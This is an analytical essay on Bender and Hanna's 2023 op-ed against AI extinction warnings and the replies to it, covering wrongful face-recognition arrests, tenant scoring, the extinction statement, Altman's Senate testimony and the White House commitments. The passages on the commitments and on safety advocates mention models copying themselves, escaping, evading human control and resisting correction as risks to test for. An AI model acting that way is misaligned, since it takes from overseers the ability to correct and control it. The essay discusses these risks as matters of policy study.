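# "AI Causes Real Harm": Bender and Hanna's 2023 Case Against Extinction Warnings, and the Replies

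## What did Bender and Hanna argue?

On 12 August 2023, *Scientific American* published an opinion article by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype*. They argued that the real threat from artificial intelligence is the harm that products on the market already do, and that warnings of human extinction are hype that distracts regulators from it.

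The op-ed appeared less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In those months, a growing number of researchers and executives spoke publicly about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some were safety advocates, who hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing it deserves priority now. Bender and Hanna, by contrast, study present harms, the damage that AI systems already do to suspects, tenants, workers and readers.

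### The authors and the pause letter

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who works on computational linguistics and the social effects of language technology. Outside her field she was best known for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Gebru and two others. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings words together by probability, with no grasp of what they mean. The four warned that very large models damage the environment and perpetuate racism, as UW News reported in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). They advised developers to weigh those harms first and to document their data carefully "rather than ingesting everything on the web".

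Two of the four, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left Google in the dispute over the paper. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research. Hanna studies the labour behind the data that AI systems learn from, and how those data worsen inequalities of race, gender and class. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, she said she meant to tell the history of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, through the workers who built it rather than the researchers who ran it.

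Most of the op-ed's case was already public by the end of March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Bender and her co-authors on that paper did not welcome the citation. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

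Their reply was about priorities and blame. The four traced the letter to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, as Coldewey reported in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (2023). They refused, in words reprinted by ACS, the Australian Computer Society, to "adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four thought that talk of powerful digital minds hides those people. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted lawmakers to require disclosure of training data and model designs,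 and to make the companies that build the systems liable.

The Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to these harms. It pointed Fox Business to its FAQ page, which listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour, concentrated economic power and environmental degradation among the harms of AI systems "of any capacity".

### The argument in five steps

Hanna had not signed the March reply. In the op-ed, she and Bender repeated its main points and added a criticism of the science behind the warnings.

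1. AI already does serious harm. Bender and Hanna name "wrongful arrests, an expanding surveillance dragnet, defamation and deep-fake pornography", then routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft by the software that manages workers.
2. Firms and their allies talk about extinction instead. The examples are the extinction statement, a one-sentence warning that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, remarks to Congress by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and "toothless voluntary commitments" that companies made at the White House.
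3. That talk rests on bad science and a false picture of language models, which have "no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason".
4. It misleads the state. Corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to such imaginary scenarios".
5. Policy should therefore rest on "solid scholarship that investigates the harms and risks of AI", by people who practise peer review.

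Bender and Hanna argue most fully for their charge of bad science. They object that much AI research comes from companies or from academics whom companies fund, that outsiders cannot reproduce it, and that its tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are said to measure. Their two examples are a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's own technical reporting on GPT-4, in which OpenAI claimed that the system solves problems absent from its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that claim, because the company would neither release nor describe the data. The complaint is a good one, because a model that has already seen an exam question and its answer may get a high mark through recall alone.

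But a claim left untested because of this kind of secrecy may still be true. Bender and Hanna also write that "AI doomers" cite this junk, but they do not name any doomers or identify any citations, so a reader cannot tell how much of the case for existential risk depends on the two documents.

Bender and Hanna support their claim that language models understand nothing with little more than an analogy. They call the models "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. Bender explained the comparison better in October 2023, in her testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives (*Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, 2023). People who play with the toy soon learn to ask only yes-or-no questions, because its answers fit only those. She argued that ChatGPT users do the same with their prompts, then credit the machine with sense that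 they supplied themselves. In the op-ed, Bender and Hanna put the burden of proof on the other side, writing that to see comprehension in the output is "something done purely on faith by AI boosters".

Bender and Hanna assert that extinction talk misdirects regulators, but they mention no bill that stalled, no agency that moved staff, and no investigation that anyone dropped. Here too, the testimony is clearer than the op-ed. Bender told Congress that talk of malevolent thinking machines is "a deflection and a distraction". In her view, it deflects by placing the potential for harm in the technology rather than in the choices of the people who build and deploy it, and it distracts by drawing attention away from ongoing harm and toward imaginary scenarios. Evidence about how much attention there is and where it goes could refute the distraction argument. The complaint about deflection could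 still hold, since a regulator with ample time for both subjects might still blame the machine and not hold the company responsible.

Bender and Hanna's demand for better research does not depend on most of their other claims. A reader could accept every harm they list, want policy based on peer-reviewed work, and still think extinction is a real danger. To conclude that present harms are the real threat and extinction is not, Bender and Hanna must show that the danger of extinction is imaginary, and for this they rely on thinly argued claims about what language models are. The op-ed also contains no legislative programme, though Bender gave Congress one that called for disclosure whenever automation is in use, documentation of training data and performance, a named person or company answerable for every output, recourse for people harmed by a system, and public money for social science and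 humanities research on technology.

### The harms on the list

Bender and Hanna name no victims in the body of the op-ed and don't say how many there were. Court files and press investigations give names and numbers for at least several of the harms.

The harms in policing are the best documented. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Robert Williams of Michigan, describes his case in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the state police for a face-recognition search, and the software returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams as a possible match. Officers put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. A detective then obtained a warrant with an application that omitted the facts that would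 have shown a magistrate how weak the evidence was. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours. Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests based on face-recognition results alone, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

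The line-up matters because it seems to confirm the software's match without adding independent evidence. When the software errs, it tends to pick somebody who resembles the suspect, so a witness who sees that face among random others will tend to pick it too. The ACLU made this point in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), about a crabber police arrested for a crime in a town more than 300 miles from his home.

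Nine days before the op-ed came out, Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit, whose police had held her for about eleven hours over a carjacking after a false facial recognition match, when she was eight months pregnant, as Popular Science reported in *Pregnant woman arrested after facial recognition tech error*. By the ACLU's count, she was the sixth person to report being falsely accused because of such a match, and all six were Black. A judge later dismissed her suit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). By June 2026 the ACLU knew of fifteen such wrongful arrests in the United States. That is a small number for so large a country, but it is surely an undercount. One of Williams's lawyers told White that people charged after a face match and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a record.

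In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a lawsuit proceed against a detective who, the plaintiff says, relied only on a face recognition match to make an arrest. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", wording that ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) took from Reuters.

The best-known housing case is that of Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who lost a flat in 2021 after an algorithm from SafeRent Solutions scored her application. She led a class action alleging discrimination by race and income. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for over $2.2 million and agreed to change its product, but admitted no fault, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Her lawyers at Cohen Milstein say the score left out housing vouchers, with which public authorities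 pay on average over 73% of the rent directly to the landlord. Applicants therefore got no credit for having most of their rent guaranteed, and the landlord could not adjust the score, the lawyers say. Because the parties settled, no court found that the algorithm discriminated. The op-ed gives no example for health care.

Face matching and tenant scoring are narrow tools, and neither is a large language model. Bender and Hanna complain that the word "AI" is too ambiguous for clear discussion, yet their list of harms mixes different technologies that go by that name. The Detroit arrests are strong evidence about police use of face recognition, but they aren't evidence about what a far more capable general system might do.

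The harms to workers are more directly tied to ChatGPT. To train a model to avoid harmful text, people must first read and label examples of it. *TIME* magazine found in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya for this, paid less than $2 an hour. From November 2021 the company sent tens of thousands of text snippets to a contractor there, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya*. This supports the op-ed's description of such work as "repetitive and often traumatic labor".

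Bender and Hanna call training data "stolen" from artists and authors, though American courts had yet to decide whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful. They are more careful about jobs. They predict that employers will lay people off and hire them back for less to correct the machine's output, and they point to the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which actors and writers were fighting such terms. Hanna repeated this view to Business Insider in October 2024, when she called a world-dominating AI "bullshit" and described the near-term dystopia as these same lay-offs and cheaper rehirings. Bender and Hanna's website, The AI Con, reprints the remark.

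Bender and Hanna's last argument is about information. Synthetic text is a "noxious and insidious pollutant", they write, because it sounds authoritative, cites no real sources and makes trustworthy ones harder to find. Earlier in 2023, in a New York lawsuit against an airline, the lawyer Steven A. Schwartz had filed a brief with precedents he got from ChatGPT. Several did not exist, and the court fined him and a colleague. Bender and Hanna recount the case in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their later book. The case shows that one lawyer trusted ChatGPT too readily, but the larger claim that the whole supply of information gets steadily worse would need a different sort of evidence.

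### The 2024 text and the book

*Scientific American* printed a revised version of the op-ed in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The magazine's web page for *AI Causes Real Harm* now has the revised text under the original headline. The 2023 text is still available in a syndicated copy in the Indian newspaper *Deccan Herald*.

Most of the changes are small. The "science-fiction maneuver" of 2023 became a "maneuver", and a paraphrase replaced the term "construct validity". The new title is blunter than the text because it uses the word "distraction", which appears in the body of neither version. The one substantial cut is in the closing list of harms that policymakers should study. The 2023 list included the "unregulated accumulation of data and computing power", the "climate costs of model training and inference" and damage to the welfare state. The 2024 list keeps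 only the disempowerment of the poor and the policing of Black and Indigenous families. The Future of Life Institute had acknowledged two of the missing harms, concentrated power and environmental damage, in its answer to critics, so the shorter list makes the two camps look further apart than they were.

The cut was probably made to save space, since Bender had raised environmental costs and the decline of social services with Congress only four months earlier. In May 2026 she was still accusing AI companies of drawing attention elsewhere to hide "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (BBC, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

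In May 2025, Bender and Hanna turned the argument into a book, *The AI Con*. Its stated aim is "preventing the harm from AI hype", and it includes cases that the op-ed lacked. In one, Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and Hanna see the same pattern in such cases, where somebody oversells an automated system, people rely on it as advertised, and someone gets hurt. They also accept that some machine learning is useful, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists where on a scan to look.

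## Did the op-ed read the 2023 statements correctly?

Bender and Hanna dismiss the extinction statement, Altman's Senate testimony and the White House commitments as "posturing" by corporate labs. They are right that nobody could enforce the White House commitments, but wrong about who signed the extinction statement and what the companies promised about discrimination.

### The extinction statement

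In the 22-word extinction statement, the signers hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put that task beside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender and Hanna paraphrase the Center for AI Safety as asserting that the risk was "akin to nuclear war and pandemics".

The sentence is about which risks should be priorities, not how likely they are. A signer could think another pandemic far more likely than extinction through AI and still want governments to work on both, because a priority also depends on how bad the outcome would be and what anyone can do about it. But Bender and Hanna had a basis for the comparison. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asks there for the "same level of effort" that the world gave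 to nuclear dangers. A reader of the release could fairly arrive at their paraphrase, though the signers endorsed only the sentence.

Bender and Hanna wrongly describe the signers as "hundreds of industry leaders", a phrase they kept in the 2024 text. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023, the day after publication, has about 376 names. By a rough count, 256 signers listed a university post, 74 listed a company, six listed both, and 40 came from charities, governments and elsewhere. Many of the 74 were research scientists and engineers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rather than leaders. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who helped write the statement and collect signatures, also say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signers are "academics who do not work for industry".

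The list of signatories was easy to misread. The Center for AI Safety put well-known people at the top, and the fifty names on the shorter version of its page include almost as many company staff (20) as university staff (22). Some of the press read the list as the op-ed did, as in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

But a university post does not make somebody an authority on AI. The list includes professors of art, chemistry and clinical haematology, and the Center sorted the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A university post does not prove independence either, since Bender and Hanna complain in the same op-ed that companies fund too many academic groups, and the list does not include funding information. Still, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were all university professors when they signed. The Center describes Hinton and Bengio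 as the two most cited computer scientists, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

Bender and Hanna also don't mention that the organisers raised concerns about present harms. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety calls it "crucial" to address the damage AI is already doing around the world, and Hendrycks lists "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks.

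However, none of it is in the sentence that people signed. The organisers explained why in a preamble, which DW noted was more than twice as long as the statement. They wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that they wanted to open up discussion of those risks. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, they said they hoped to move existential risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions the public treats as respectable.

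### Altman's testimony

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor known for criticizing contemporary AI. According to Bender and Hanna, Altman "alluded to" the risk of extinction by suggesting that generative AI tools could go "quite wrong".

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the exchange. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and asked Altman what his was. Altman talked only about jobs. Marcus later said that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had "never told us what his worst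 fear actually is". Blumenthal then let Altman answer again.

This time Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen "in a lot of different ways". He then said, in the line that Bender and Hanna quote from, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Hendrix's text is a rush transcript, but CBS News (2023) reported the same words.

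Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman mostly named more ordinary harms than extinction. He expected AI to automate some jobs away entirely. He told Senator Josh Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade people, with an election coming the next year, was "one of my areas of greatest concern". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under strict licensing, he suggested changing people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He came closest to describing a rogue machine in his reply to Senator John Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed safety tests, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape.

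"Alluded" is a fair word, given what Blumenthal had just read out and how Marcus had pressed, but it is an inference. Altman did not mention extinction in his answer, and his words would fit any grave harm. Bender and Hanna's phrase "generative AI tools" is less fair. Altman had told Blumenthal minutes earlier that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for what may come on the way to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and not for what models could do at the time. A warning about such systems isn't a claim that the ChatGPT of 2023 might end the world, even if one doubts that they are near or even possible.

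Bender and Hanna could have made a better complaint about vagueness, which is that a memorable phrase can alarm legislators without giving them anything to check. A senator asked one of the best-informed people in the industry twice for his worst fear, and got only the phrase "quite wrong". Senator Dick Durbin soon repeated it as an example of dangers described "in terms which are hard to forget".

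### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Bender and Hanna write that the companies' executives promised to curtail "the most significant sources of AI risks", thereby "hinting at existential threats over real ones".

The phrase about significant sources comes from the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which says that testing before release would guard against "some of the most significant sources of AI risks". It gives biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples and adds AI's "broader societal effects". Bender and Hanna dropped "some of" and everything after "risks", so the reader has to guess what the sources are.

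The pledges themselves are in a separate document with almost the same title, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The companies agreed to red-team their major new models, which means having people attack a system to find its faults. They would look at five things in particular:

- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to get
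- whether it helps with hacking
- what it can do with tools or physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks "such as bias and discrimination"

Self-replication is the item closest to the rogue machines that Bender and Hanna call a fantasy, so they had some basis for the word "hinting". They had no basis for the phrase "over real ones", because the companies promised more than testing. They also promised to report on their models' effects on fairness and bias, and to prioritize research on avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. Officials wrote in the fact sheet that AI's track record shows "the insidiousness and prevalence of these dangers".

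A stronger objection is that the commitments mentioning particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in comments published by CNAS (2023) that this exempted every system no more capable than GPT-4 and apparently all narrow-purpose systems. Those commitments therefore did not cover the face recognition software in Detroit, the tenant scores in Massachusetts, or the version of ChatGPT people were then using. Fist thought it important to regulate narrow systems, but he thought voluntary pledges would hardly work for them because far too many companies can build them. The promise to label AI-generated material applied only to sound and images, so it did not address the synthetic text that Bender and Hanna call a pollutant.

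They also call the commitments "toothless", and later research supports this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no tests and scored sixteen companies, including nine that joined after July 2023, on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every risk on the list, including bias.

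Some of the promises were too vague to break. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores measure disclosure, so a company may have done more than it published, and it might have done much of that work even without a pledge. The government did not set up any way to monitor the companies or penalise those that fell short.

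Officials had called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* later found that the United States still had no binding rules requiring companies to follow through, though several people told the magazine that the pledges had been a quick and flexible start. Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges were never withdrawn. It is right to call them "toothless", because a company could break them without penalty. The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did.

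### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Bender and Hanna use "posturing" to mean that the companies have something to gain from warnings of doom. Bender still held this view in her 2026 remarks to the BBC, where she also spoke of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab.

One version of the charge is that the warnings serve as advertising. "Doomsaying is great marketing," according to a commentary in The Wire Science, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and businesses will fear being left behind if they ignore it. Governments may likewise fear that too little investment or too much regulation will let China get ahead. The suspicion is reasonable, because Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement while building the systems in question.

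Altman had given the Senate a reason for doing both. He argued that releasing weak and imperfect systems gives society time to adapt, whereas building a very powerful one in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. The argument is coherent, and it also closely fits his company's commercial interests.

The other version of the charge is about regulation. Altman asked Congress for a new agency to license the most capable models, and a rich laboratory can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer can. He did say that small companies, individual researchers and open-source projects should be exempt, but a start-up would still need a licence once it caught up with OpenAI. However, the witnesses did not split between big companies in favour of an agency and their critics against it, as the charge would suggest. Marcus, who told the senators that the big companies' plan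 "boils down to trust us", supported an agency, while IBM's Montgomery opposed one.

Defenders of the statement, such as Brauner and Chan, answer the charge that it was an industry ploy by noting that most signers had no product to sell. The list of signers supports this. This point answers the charge against the professors but does little to answer it for the executives, who could have signed for selfish reasons even if others signed out of worry.

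Defenders can also point to Meta, which was developing large models of its own. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, and The Decoder remarked on the absence of Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist. A later copy of the center's list does include at least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. If talk of extinction were such good advertising, Meta's leaders would have had a reason to sign. This is weak evidence, since they may have judged that licensing would hurt them more than the publicity would help. At most it shows that the companies did not all see the same advantage in the warning.

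But suppose the charge is true of every executive who signed. If an executive would sign whether or not the danger is real, his signature is not evidence either way and should not change a reader's estimate of the danger. Bender and Hanna can disregard Altman's signature, but they cannot count it as evidence that the danger is imaginary. Likewise, the fact that they went on to sell a book about AI hype is no reason to think their argument false.

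Without the company signatures, the list from the first two days still includes about 256 people with university posts. Brauner and Chan write that many of them have explained why they are worried. Bender and Hanna don't respond to any of those explanations in the op-ed.

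## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Bender and Hanna don't specify exactly what extinction talk diverts from present harms. It could be public concern, if people who hear about extinction then worry less about wrongful arrests. It could be money and media coverage, since a donor can't give the same dollar to both causes. Or it could be government attention, because a legislature passes only so many laws in a session. One of these claims could be true while the others are false. The op-ed itself makes the claim about government, which is the hardest to test.

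### Why critics expect a trade-off

Other critics explained more fully than Bender and Hanna how talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms. The longest account comes from four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments, academics and funders can address only some problems at once, and that attention clusters because people take cues from one another about what matters. They conclude that making extinction a "global priority", as the signers of the extinction statement asked, "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. They compare extinction from AI to a large asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, they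 argue, because a strike is improbable and the money does more good elsewhere.

They also think that rules written for one danger can make another harder to address. Limits on the open release of models and datasets make sense to someone who fears an autonomous system loose on the internet, but they could hamper efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a shorter version of the argument in Undark, in the essay where he called doomsaying "great marketing". He grants that society can in theory attend to both kinds of harm, but writes that in practice "money and attention are finite", and that the Center for AI Safety seemed to acknowledge this by using the word "priority". He adds that companies might prefer a focus on extinction because reducing bias or job losses takes staff and money, whereas he expects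 action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories.

Attention given to extinction need not come from present harms, even though attention is finite. Richards and colleagues worry that it will come from climate change and pandemics, in which case the tenants and suspects whom AI harms now would lose nothing. They also concede that talk of rogue superintelligence may draw policymakers towards AI safety in general. The signers asked for "a global priority alongside" others, which is a weaker demand than asking for extinction to come first.

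Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". Limited time alone doesn't support this asymmetry, because an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. The asymmetry depends on their judgment that extinction is very unlikely and that people would see the danger coming.

### The replies from safety advocates

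Safety advocates do not seem to have written a substantial reply to the op-ed itself. They mostly answer the wider complaint, and some of their answers predate the op-ed. Dan Hendrycks gave the shortest answer when the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Calo would agree that they can, but the disagreement is over what societies do when time is short.

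Brauner and Chan published a fuller answer on 10 August 2023, two days before the op-ed. They argue that present harms and extinction risk share causes, so addressing those causes reduces both. One cause is that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is a health system's algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and it discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had historically spent less on them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. For example, the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles for efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Brauner and Chan fear that the same pressures would lead firms and governments to hand more and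 more control to systems whose goals nobody has got right.

They propose four measures:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI
- independent audits of AI laboratories, with safety standards that governments enforce
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in the riskiest areas, such as lethal autonomous weapons
- more spending on safety, transparency and social effects, and less on making systems smarter

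The argument is stronger for accountability than for technology. An independent auditor can check for both racial bias and signs that a model evades human control, and would need similar legal powers for each. But the hospital algorithm failed because somebody chose a bad measure, and its owners could correct it by choosing a better one, whereas safety advocates fear a system that resists correction. Policies also differ in what they cover. A government that monitors very large amounts of computing power will learn a lot about the next big language model, but not about a landlord's tenant score. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and claim only that there is "much room for collaboration".

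### What the public worries about

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which cites the op-ed as a source of the complaint. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the tone would be the same across groups.

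Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential risk did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what the same headlines did to people's ratings of present harms:

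| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, give the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had made no difference. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

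One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Perhaps the harm from a biased algorithm seems smaller when compared with human extinction. But the effect did not recur in the third study, a larger one in which each participant rated more outcomes. Of the other five estimates, four are too uncertain to be much evidence, and the fifth points in the opposite direction. People in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

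Reading a few headlines once is not much like living through years of news coverage. A bigger limitation is that participants can rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each, whereas a committee chair who spends a morning on one has to take that time from something else. The experiments are good evidence that fearing extinction does not make people fear present harms less, but little evidence of how institutions divide their time.

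Extinction may not have held much of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want governments to guard against existential risk, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how campaigners could win public support for that. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If that is right, a present harm did more for public interest in regulation than the warnings of 2023.

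### Money and media coverage

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the distraction argument philosophically in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, critics hold that extinction talk inflates investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and turns legislators' attention to technology that does not yet exist. They ask whether each supposed effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

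Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. On the executives' warnings, they observe that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the risks of their products. They find the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they allow for some trade-offs. Somebody worried about present harms might pay to remove bias from a training dataset, while somebody worried about extinction might consider that a waste of money.

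Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral. For its evidence on searches and funding, it also relies on a single analysis, which Erich Grunewald wrote in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety advocates, but he was open about the weaknesses of his evidence.

Grunewald used Google data to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about other AI topics. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. The fall in copyright searches fits the distraction argument, although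 people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald thought his model was certainly too simple, since events he left out could have affected both kinds of search.

Grunewald's other indicators are equally weak evidence for the same conclusion. Critics of extinction talk, including Bender, gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of warnings in spring 2023 as before it, and Bender's following jumped. Major foundations kept funding work on present harms. DAIR, where Hanna works, received a large grant that year, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But grants take months to arrange, so a shift in donors' priorities might not have shown up by then.

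More recent evidence about money is mostly anecdotal. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher in Washington, said on Bender and Hanna's podcast in May 2026 that effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on existential risk, were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). Such spending could influence which problems politicians hear about. It would be the kind of diversion the distraction argument describes only if the same donors would otherwise have funded work on present harms, and Maréchal did not suggest that they would.

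### What governments did

The best evidence for the critics comes from Britain, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities and loss of human control. The fourth combined election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it favoured speculative risks over real harms.

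In its introduction to the summit, the UK government wrote that the narrow scope was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias or mass automation, which it thought existing international bodies and national policies could handle better. This reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, because a rogue model would affect every country at once, while a biased benefits system mostly affects one. But a summit draws ministers' attention to its subject, and present harms got a quarter of the discussion of risk. Even Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out.

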